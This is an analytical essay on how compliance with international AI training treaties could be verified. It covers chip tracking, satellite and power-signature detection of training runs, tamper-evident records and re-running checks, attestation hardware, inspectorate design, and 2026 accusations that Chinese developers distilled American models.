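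Chemical weapons look much harder to police when the comparison is about developing them rather than using them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes similar controls for AI chips, says the OPCW's inspections and audits make it difficult for states to hide chemical programmes. But Syria kept part of its programme hidden for more than a decade. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations in 2013, and the OPCW now has reason to believe there were about 100 more, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

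The OPCW had well-founded suspicions for years but found Syria's hidden weapons only after the Assad government fell. A large AI training run may be easier to locate than a chemical workshop, which can be small and supplied without attracting attention. The training run needs thousands of advanced chips, a lot of power and cooling, and equipment from a few suppliers.

Once inspectors are inside the right building, the advantage shifts to those looking for chemical weapons. A nerve agent found in a civilian plant is very hard to explain innocently. Chemical traces can also last for years, and the chlorine cylinder from Kafr Zeita still yielded evidence after eight. A chip used for a banned training run can start lawful work immediately afterwards and look no different. AI inspectors therefore have to rely on records, which the accused state may have kept, altered or deleted.

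How much harder a use breach would be to adjudicate than a chemical attack depends on what the AI system did. If it carried out a cyberattack that shut down hospitals, the victims would know that something had happened, as they do after a gas attack. Investigators would still have to show that an AI system was responsible, a problem with no close chemical equivalent, because a human hacker might have caused the same damage. They would also have to show who was operating the system, much as investigators had to identify who carried out the chlorine attacks in Syria.

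Some deployments would leave no visible sign of a breach. Two countries might promise to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but a missile would leave the same crater whether or not an officer had approved the strike. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should manage behaviour when they cannot verify capabilities, as they did in 1925, when the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production. That approach works best when outsiders can recognise the effects of the banned behaviour, and even then they can respond only after the harm is done.

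Much of the claimed difference therefore comes from comparing different kinds of breach. Secret production of chemical weapons is also hard to detect, and gas attacks are hard to attribute. The remaining difference is in how inspectors establish what happened. Inspectors who reach a chemical site can often test the material itself, while inspectors of a data centre or a deployed AI system depend largely on records. AI accusations would be easier to deny to the extent that the accused controls those records and can change them unnoticed.

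## Estimates of the traces a banned training run would leave

An accuser who distrusts the accused state's records needs evidence from outside that state's control. Arms control negotiators have long relied on national technical means, such as spy satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* applies the term to any method that needs little or no access to the suspected country. An outsider looking for a banned training run could track the chips, locate the building and its power supply, find people who worked on the project, or study the finished model. No government has yet had to prove a breach this way, so judgments about how well it would work rest on engineering estimates.

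### How large the run would be

How much there is to find depends on the size of the run. Suppose a treaty like Daley's bans undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, 100,000 chips perform

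100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

and reach 10²⁶ after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts (MW). The whole cluster would therefore need about 120 MW, as much as 110,000 American homes.

Newer chips shorten the run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, converts other chips into H100-equivalents, and the figures in its study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), imply that one Nvidia B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 B200s would finish the run in under 12 days.

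Sites of this size already operate lawfully. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists a data centre in Nebraska with 199,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in 14 or 15 days. Its computing equipment has a capacity of 237 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole facility typically needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, so this one would need roughly 310 MW.

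### Chip purchases and shipments

Chips leave a paper trail because few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argues that even classified government programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had identified the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use these data in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is ten times the number of chips the 29-day run needs.

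Investigators might do better with help from chip makers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a deal in which the United States and China would jointly audit chip factories and customer records. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could then track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough for three such runs at once. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

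Estimates of smuggling are rougher still. Epoch AI added up public allegations that chips had gone to China in violation of US export controls, and counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. To allow for undetected cases, it assumed a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, drawing partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then combined the result with an estimate from the resale market inside China, which gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

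Sales and shipping records can last for years, and catching one smuggler can expose many earlier shipments. But these records show only who had the means to train a model. Most large buyers want chips for ordinary business, and missing chips may be in a warehouse or with an uncatalogued small company. Someone who smuggles chips may break export law without doing anything that an AI treaty bans.

### Buildings and cooling equipment

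Satellite images can be used to check some of a data centre owner's claims about it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an image analyst examined a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The company building it announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

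The analyst also studied Colossus, a data centre in Memphis owned by the AI company xAI. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling equipment gave an estimated power capacity of 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. Aerial photographs had also shown 35 gas turbines at the site, although the available permits covered only 15. The photographs could prove this violation because the permits limited the number of turbines, which can be counted from the air.

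Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. They base this on a test in which image-classifying software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Larger sites are easier to recognise because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

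The table combines their descriptions with the time each cluster would need to reach 10²⁶ operations on its own.

| Cluster | Power, at about 1 kilowatt per chip | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 29 days | A very large cooling plant that would be difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 9.5 months | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of this size |
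| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 8 years | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site small enough to escape notice could not finish the run in a useful time, so a state would have to combine several sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each if it already had the chips.

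The 10 MW limit may also be too optimistic. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a large country, and the Federation of American Scientists' analyst doubts that anyone could reliably find even very large ones without knowing where to look. The software's score also doesn't reflect how many warehouses and factories it would mistake for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the limit rests on a single analysis, though they add that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They would not rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips going undetected if a state were actively hiding its sites.

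A building and its archived images can last for decades, but they cannot show which chips are inside. The most likely innocent explanation is that the building is an ordinary data centre, since Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to non-AI work. Secrecy is also weak evidence of a violation, because lawful builders use code names and vague zoning terms to hide their plans too, as Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center* describes.

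### Electricity and the same site on an ordinary month

AI clusters tend to draw a high, steady load. So do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and a steady load of that size could come from any of these users. Electricity records last as long as the utility keeps them, but outsiders need its help to see them. Satellites can measure a site's heat without that help, but only while the site is running.

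If the 100,000-chip site spent 29 days answering customers' questions instead of training a model, its building, chips and cooling equipment would be the same. Its average power use might be lower, but cooling equipment indicates only how much power a site could use. At Memphis, even the estimate of that capacity spanned a factor of 2.5.

Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it.

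Outsiders can therefore gather strong evidence of a country's computing capacity, but only weak evidence of what it is used for. If a country lawfully runs ten such data centres, finding one of them barely changes the odds that it broke a limit on training. If the treaty also required countries to declare every large site, finding an undeclared one would prove a breach by itself. Negotiators who want outsiders to be able to prove violations should limit things that outsiders can count, or require countries to declare them.

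### Telling training from other work

A power meter may be able to detect training from a regular cycle in power use. Thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange, and this cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole facility's supply could reveal the cycle. Its frequency drifts as equipment slows down or overheats, so the paper used a technique from sonar that tracks a tone as its pitch changes.

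On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of meter readings. It gave a false alarm in 1% of cases when the facility was mainly answering users' requests. The meter must take at least two readings a second.

Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about 96, but only if innocent facilities behave like the simulated one. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other lawful work can have a similar cycle, such as processing a large batch of requests or running a repetitive program unrelated to AI. If one in ten innocent facilities ran such work and always triggered the alarm, the false-alarm rate would rise to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%, and the ratio would fall to about 9.

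Lawful training is a bigger problem. A compute threshold permits runs below it. The meter cannot show how large a run is or which of several runs produced the signal. If half of compliant facilities are training something below the threshold, the ratio is only about 2.

In the simulations, the most effective method of disguising the rhythm hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still exposed 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training with this method also took 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, so all their detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is.

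In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured real hardware, but only a single Nvidia H200 chip. They clamped a probe around its power cables and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished between training, running finished models and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the data they used to develop it.

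They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the software on each disguise after adapting it to the other three. It still detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. An additional rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own sensors instead. Gargiulo and Kulp report that this method averaged 98.2% accuracy across 20 kinds of disguise, but only 42.6% on the hardest. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training needs about three times as much energy as using a finished model to process the same amount of text, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust the model. That difference would help an outsider only if they knew how much text the chips had processed.

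None of these methods works entirely from outside. The accused state would have to let somebody install a meter or probe and protect it from tampering, and its own software could falsify the chips' sensor readings. The signal also disappears when the run ends, so a meter has to be in place beforehand.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People who worked on a training run can say what it was for, which inspectors cannot learn from chips and buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among six largely independent ways to check compliance. These three need little new technology. But whether anyone blows the whistle depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews are less reliable when staff lie well.

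Intelligence agencies can act without the accused state's consent, but their findings are hard for other governments to check. An accuser may be unable to reveal an excellent source inside a laboratory. AI could also make intercepted messages less persuasive. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, expects AI to flood the world with disinformation and noise, and argues that human sources will therefore matter more.

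A witness may report a violation that never happened, because they are mistaken, hold a grudge or work for the accuser. But what witnesses know can outlast every other trace. Years after the anthrax had gone, insiders from the Soviet biological weapons programme helped to establish what the plant in Sverdlovsk had been making.

### The finished model

A state might reveal a banned run by releasing a model that seems too capable for the computing power the state has declared. This evidence lasts as long as outsiders can use the model or keep its outputs, but a state that keeps the model secret leaves no such evidence.

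A model's abilities are also weak evidence of how much computing was used to train it, because training methods keep improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. On that estimate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The accused can therefore say that its researchers found a better method, which may well be true. It might also have trained the model on another model's outputs, a practice known as distillation.

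An accuser would have to show that no known method could produce such a model below the threshold. The accuser could hardly do so if the accused had made a real discovery and kept it secret.

### Disputes that better sensors would not settle

Even if both sides knew every operation that every chip had performed, they could disagree about what counts as one run. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and another in the same country later continues the training with 5 × 10²⁵. Each stage is below the threshold of 10²⁶, but the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶. The accuser could call this one banned run, while the accused state could call it two lawful runs.

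Similar questions arise when a developer splits a run between sites. Scher and Thiergart compare the practice to structuring in finance, which means dividing a large transaction into small ones to stay under a limit. Companies also have lawful reasons to train across several data centres, and Google did so for its Gemini models. A treaty could add together all the training that went into a model, but it would still have to specify whether the total includes failed attempts or experiments that taught the developers what to do.

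Existing proposals leave much open about which training runs would be banned. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four limit total training, at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Only one of the four also sets a numerical limit on further training of an existing model, banning it above 10²³ operations. Another would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable.

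The other dispute concerns runs that stay below the threshold but produce the kind of model it was meant to prevent. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A state that trained it then would have obeyed the treaty's text, but its rival could complain that the rule no longer served any purpose. Scher and Thiergart themselves call training compute "a highly imperfect proxy for risk". But better methods also improve the largest permitted runs, so a fixed threshold could still hold back the most capable models of the day.

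The parties could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but this would make breaches harder to find. Scher and Thiergart also report that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Together with the gains in training methods, this would cut the power needed for a given model by a factor of 4.8 a year, or 23 in two years. A run that needs a 120 MW site today would then need a site of only about 5 MW, half the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

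## Designs and tests of records that could prove compliance

Evidence gathered from outside a country shows how much computing power it has, but little about how it used that power. An AI treaty could fill that gap by requiring data centre operators to create records while their chips are running, in a form the operators could not secretly alter later. Investigators of a gas attack never get such records and have to work with whatever traces the attack left. This is the best reason to think that AI disputes might be easier to settle than chemical ones, although no AI treaty requires such records yet.

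### A record made while the chips run

Most proposals involve some version of the same steps. Each country first registers its AI chips and declares what it uses them for. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed.

Second, equipment at the data centre commits the operator to a record of what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, in which devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would copy the traffic and compute a hash of it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the data. If anyone changes the data, the hash no longer matches, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The operator could also monitor the link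 to the inspectors to check that it carried nothing else.

Third, the inspectors pick some of the records at random. The operator sends the original data for those records to a separate facility that both sides trust. Computers there compare the data with the hashes, re-run the work and report only whether it matches the declaration. For example, if the operator declared that its chips spent an hour answering customers' questions, running the same model on those questions should produce the same answers.

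Fourth, if the results do not match or records are missing, the inspectors ask for an explanation, and they visit the site if the explanation does not satisfy them.

Inspectors do not need to re-run much. If a share *p* of the records is false and they check *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

By this formula, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, 3,200 checks would detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with a probability of 96%, however many records there were. Hiding a large training run would require falsifying a much larger share. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100 chips takes about 29 days, or 8% of a year. If every record covered the same amount of computing and false records always failed the re-run, 36 checks of the site's records for that year would catch the run with a probability of about 95%.

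### What a missing record would prove

Without such records, an accuser has to show that the chips were training a model and that the run exceeded the threshold. If the treaty required operators to account for all their computing, unexplained computing would itself be a breach, and the accuser wouldn't need to prove what it was for. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could also make refusal to cooperate a violation, and that nuclear inspectors can already presume that an uncooperative state is hiding something worse.

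A treaty duty to keep records would also make gaps in them stronger evidence of a breach. A busy data centre is weak evidence, but if a country has agreed to keep records and has the equipment to do so, a missing week of records is unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

Some gaps in the records would remain because chips break down. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from Meta's published figures on its own training, that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A treaty would therefore have to tolerate some gaps, and a cheater could try to stay within the limit. If the treaty allowed 1% of a country's computing to go unexplained, a state with one site of 100,000 H100s would need about eight years to finish the 29-day run within that limit. A state with ten such sites would need less than ten months. A cap on the total amount of unexplained computing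 would therefore be safer than a percentage.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same principle to stocks and factories. Members have to declare them, so an undeclared stock is a breach whatever the state meant to do with it. The convention can't apply this principle to a gas attack, because a government that has decided to use sarin will not report the attack to inspectors. An AI treaty has a similar weakness, since a government planning a banned run could use chips it never registered.

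### Three groups of proposals

Baker and colleagues start with what inspectors would need to establish: that the operator did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that registered data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the country has no hidden data centres. A cheater will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

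They propose six overlapping layers of verification. Three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The other three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters combined with partial re-running. Each layer could in principle check all four points, so a state would have to evade several at once. They also warn that states could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

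Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rely more on physical access. They would track chips from the factory and have each data centre show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run. Most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research, but they think inspections can often substitute for the missing technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their report, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. The chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code, and there would be less to prove from records.

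A third proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), comes from researchers in China and the West. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Judging by the names, inspections and interviews would belong to the first group, re-running to the second, and chip features and network devices to the third. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

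These proposals are more alike than different. They differ mainly in how much they would rely on people rather than equipment, which matters because inspectors are available now and most of the equipment is not.

### Tests of re-running

AI work is harder to re-run than an ordinary calculation because the same model can give different answers to the same question. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and a tiny difference can change a word and everything after it. An accused state could blame any mismatch in a re-run on these rounding differences.

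Karvonen and colleagues had the checker use the same random seed as the original run, the number that fixes a model's random choices between words. More than 98% of the tokens (words or parts of words) then matched. They also tested whether the check could catch a company secretly running a cheaper, compressed version of a model. With 300 tokens to compare, the check ranked the compressed version more suspicious than the honest one over 99.9% of the time. One subtler change was harder to detect when the honest runs came from different kinds of chips.

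This test concerned dishonest suppliers, but it could also help verify compliance with a treaty. If re-running confirms that chips spent their time answering users, those chips had less time for hidden training. There would be even less to dispute if the re-run results matched exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a model's results repeat exactly, apparently with little loss of speed.

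Training is harder to re-run because it takes so long, so Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, checked only short segments. The person training the model saves its state at regular intervals and commits to a hash of what was saved. A checker then picks ten segments of 50 steps each, re-runs them from the saved states and compares the results. In the main experiment, the researchers applied this method and some statistical checks to 1,620 honest and dishonest training runs of three small models.

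| Type of run | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Honest | 0% rejected for two of the models, 4.4% for the third |
| Tampered with throughout, or trained on corrupted data | None accepted |
| 10% of the run invented | 31% to 47% accepted |
| 30% invented | 2% to 4% accepted |
| 50% invented | None accepted |

All the wrongly rejected runs came from one model, but even for that model, the check was about 22 times as likely to reject a run that was 30% invented as to reject an honest one. A rejection is therefore useful evidence, though a laboratory that declared 100 honest runs a year would face about four false accusations at that error rate. Checking more segments would catch smaller fabrications. Under the sampling formula, checking 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% invented.

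Nguyen and colleagues also tried to judge the runs from the statistics the trainer reported, without re-running anything. These methods did little better than chance on invented runs. A log can therefore look normal and still be false, so a treaty that required logs but no re-running would give inspectors little protection against a determined cheater.

The largest of these models had about 500,000 parameters, and the model that answered one question in 80 ways had more than 400,000 times as many. Nobody has shown that the error rates would be similar at that scale. Researchers have also fooled earlier versions of this kind of check, and detectors that classify work by its power use have missed some disguised training.

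A zero-knowledge proof could, in theory, remove the need for a trusted facility, because it lets an operator prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, also finds that such proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models.

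### Sensors that know what to expect

The record can also make physical sensors more useful. Detectors that look for signs of training have to recognise every disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested only for departures from a chip's declared work. A probe recorded the current into one Nvidia H200 chip while the chip answered questions or sat idle, and software learned the pattern. The software then flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training, including five kinds of disguised training, though it had been given no examples of training, disguised or not.

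An alarm in this system indicates that the chip is running an undeclared program, which may not be AI training. The alarm also went off almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Under a treaty that requires complete declarations, it should go off in these cases, because the operator has to explain the discrepancy. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

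False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run should cause. The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If someone tampers with that recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure, so inspectors would need to witness the recording and test the monitor with known training.

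Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips, they put the worst case at 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose the strictest limits on how the chips operate, the figure would fall to 5.9%.

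Records and re-running therefore made the meter about 20 times more informative, but the remaining 5.9% margin could still hide a large amount of computation at a very large site. If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100s, a state could in theory complete 10²⁶ operations within that margin in about six and a half months. This is an upper limit on what a state could hide, since it assumes that every condition favors the cheater. Even so, inspectors could not rely on power readings and re-running alone at a site of this size.

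### Attestation and what is ready

Another option is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware or software about what it has run. Companies already sell systems that do this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems in which the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. These systems also encrypt the data passing between several AI chips. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) listed the lack of support for more than one chip as the main limitation. Large training runs still need far more chips than these systems link together.

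The bigger problem is that a state accused of a banned run owns the hardware and has physical access to it. Companies designed these features to protect customers from the cloud provider's software. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, such hardware isn't designed to withstand someone with physical access. The accused state may also distrust a signature that depends on a foreign manufacturer, and its rival may distrust one that depends on a manufacturer in the accused state.

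Ansari argues that treaty hardware needs to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspection, but need not be tamper-proof. This standard is sensible because it fits the rule about missing records. If the treaty makes a broken seal a breach, inspectors do not have to find out what the state did after breaking it. They still have to examine the seals regularly, and the seals have to be hard to forge.

The table shows which parts of such a system existed in late 2026.

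| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sales and customs records | An international register |
| Inspections | Well-tested practice from other treaties | Trained AI inspectors and agreed access |
| Attestation | Commercial products | Protection against the owner of the chips |
| Devices that hash network traffic | A design and many of the components | A complete, tested device |
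| Re-running a finished model's work | Successful tests and a pilot under construction | A facility that rival states both trust |
| Re-running training | Tests on very small models | Tests at realistic scale |
| Treaty-grade meters inside chips | Designs, and counters built for other purposes | A secure working prototype |

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty, such as meters inside chips and proofs of training, were among the least mature. According to one estimate in Ansari's paper, chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

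Some of the simpler parts may be ready sooner. Amodo, a hardware company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network devices with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running another testbed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the technology's success, so the team's results will be more informative than the companies' own descriptions.

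### Hidden chips, secrecy and refusal

Even perfect records would cover only registered chips. Analysts who traced the world's AI chips estimated that about a million might be unaccounted for, and Cankaya and colleagues say their device does not address undeclared chips. If inspectors could catch 99% of violations at registered sites but only 40% of hidden clusters, a state that wanted to cheat would hide a cluster. The register would still help, because cameras would make it difficult to move chips out of known sites, and finding a hidden cluster would be enough to prove a breach.

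The network device is designed to keep the results of a hidden run from leaving a registered data centre, but it would not stop the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, unless re-running becomes exact, an operator could in the worst case get a large finished model past the device in under three days.

Secrecy would be an obstacle whenever inspectors asked for the data behind a hash, because the facility re-running the computation would have to receive models, code and users' questions. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order". Military and intelligence work would be especially sensitive. A treaty could exempt it, but the exempt chips would then be an obvious place to carry out a banned run.

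Finally, a state could refuse access or switch the equipment off. Everyone would know that it had broken the rules on records, but not whether it was training anything. A refusal is easy to prove but can be hard to reverse, as Russia's refusal of New START inspections showed. Records would help most against a state that wants to cheat while remaining in the agreement, because it has to produce a false account that passes the checks.

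### Who would judge

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI treaty under which certain anomalies in monitoring data would automatically trigger an inspection. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any chip readings states volunteered. Challenge inspections for chemical weapons depend on one state accusing another, but under this treaty no government would have to risk a quarrel with a great power by making the accusation.

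The proposal is for a new inspectorate with institutions like the OPCW's and monitoring that borrows from the organisation preparing to verify the nuclear test ban, which has a network of 337 facilities. The proposal's data on 33 treaties suggest that such a body would suit an agreement among many countries. Inspectors came from an international institution in 47% of the multilateral cases but only 5% of the bilateral ones, where the parties nearly always inspected each other. A treaty between only the United States and China would therefore be unusual if it relied on neutral inspectors.

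Pay would make staffing difficult. By one estimate, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Automatic triggers for inspections suit AI better than gas attacks, because instruments can continuously measure missing records or unexplained computing. But governments would have to agree on the trigger levels beforehand. If the levels were too low, false alarms would cause many needless inspections, and if they were too high, a cheater could stay below them. An accused state might still dispute the readings, but it would have more trouble claiming that a rival had invented the complaint if both had accepted the same trigger levels years earlier.

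A trigger can start an inspection, but it doesn't establish what a gap in the records means. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks. After that, inspectors could ask for a temporary pause at the data centre or seek partial penalties. For attribution, Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and host governments to report violations they discover. A government that failed to report a large run on its own territory would have to explain why it hadn't noticed. Its failure to report would be easier to establish than who ordered the run.

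Even with such records, the final decision would still depend on a vote. Baker and colleagues point out that the nuclear inspectorate checks compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. If an AI inspectorate did the same, the United States and China could each veto any response. A joint commission that decided by consensus would have the same weakness. A treaty could state in advance that a missing record or a refused inspection counts as a breach and suspends certain benefits unless the members vote otherwise. This would put the burden of winning a vote on the accused rather than on the accusers, who needed a two-thirds majority to impose consequences in the Syrian case.

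## Accusations of illicit AI training in 2026

In 2026, American officials and companies accused Chinese developers of training AI models on rivals' outputs and of using chips that the US government wants to keep from them. No treaty forbids either practice, and the accusers instead invoked US export controls and AI companies' terms of service. These cases can therefore show how accusation and denial proceed when the evidence is digital, but not how a treaty body would rule. Treaty designers recommend keeping records for inspectors and letting a neutral facility re-run work, but nobody had agreed to do either, so each side relied largely on records it controlled.

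### Earlier accusations of distillation

The most common accusation was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this lawfully to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when a competitor secretly does it with a model whose terms of service forbid it.

In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic made a similar accusation about its Claude models against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic restricts access to Claude in China, and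 it claimed that the three companies got around this through resellers, one of which ran tens of thousands of accounts at once (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI made similar complaints. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also reported his argument that models built this way might not keep up as American companies got better at blocking distillation.

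Outsiders had little independent evidence. One apparent clue was that Moonshot's model, Kimi, reportedly sometimes introduced itself as Claude. China-US Focus printed Claude's explanation that a user had probably misconfigured the software. Kimi might also have picked up the name from Claude conversations posted online. Distillation from Claude could cause the same mistake, so the clue did little to show whether Moonshot was guilty.

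### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing-based start-up, released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest from a Chinese developer, and it did well at coding and reasoning. On 22 July, Kratsios alleged on X that Moonshot had covertly carried out large-scale distillation of Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model.

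Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. The word "likely" suggests that the US government had better information about Moonshot's access to the chips than about how it used them.

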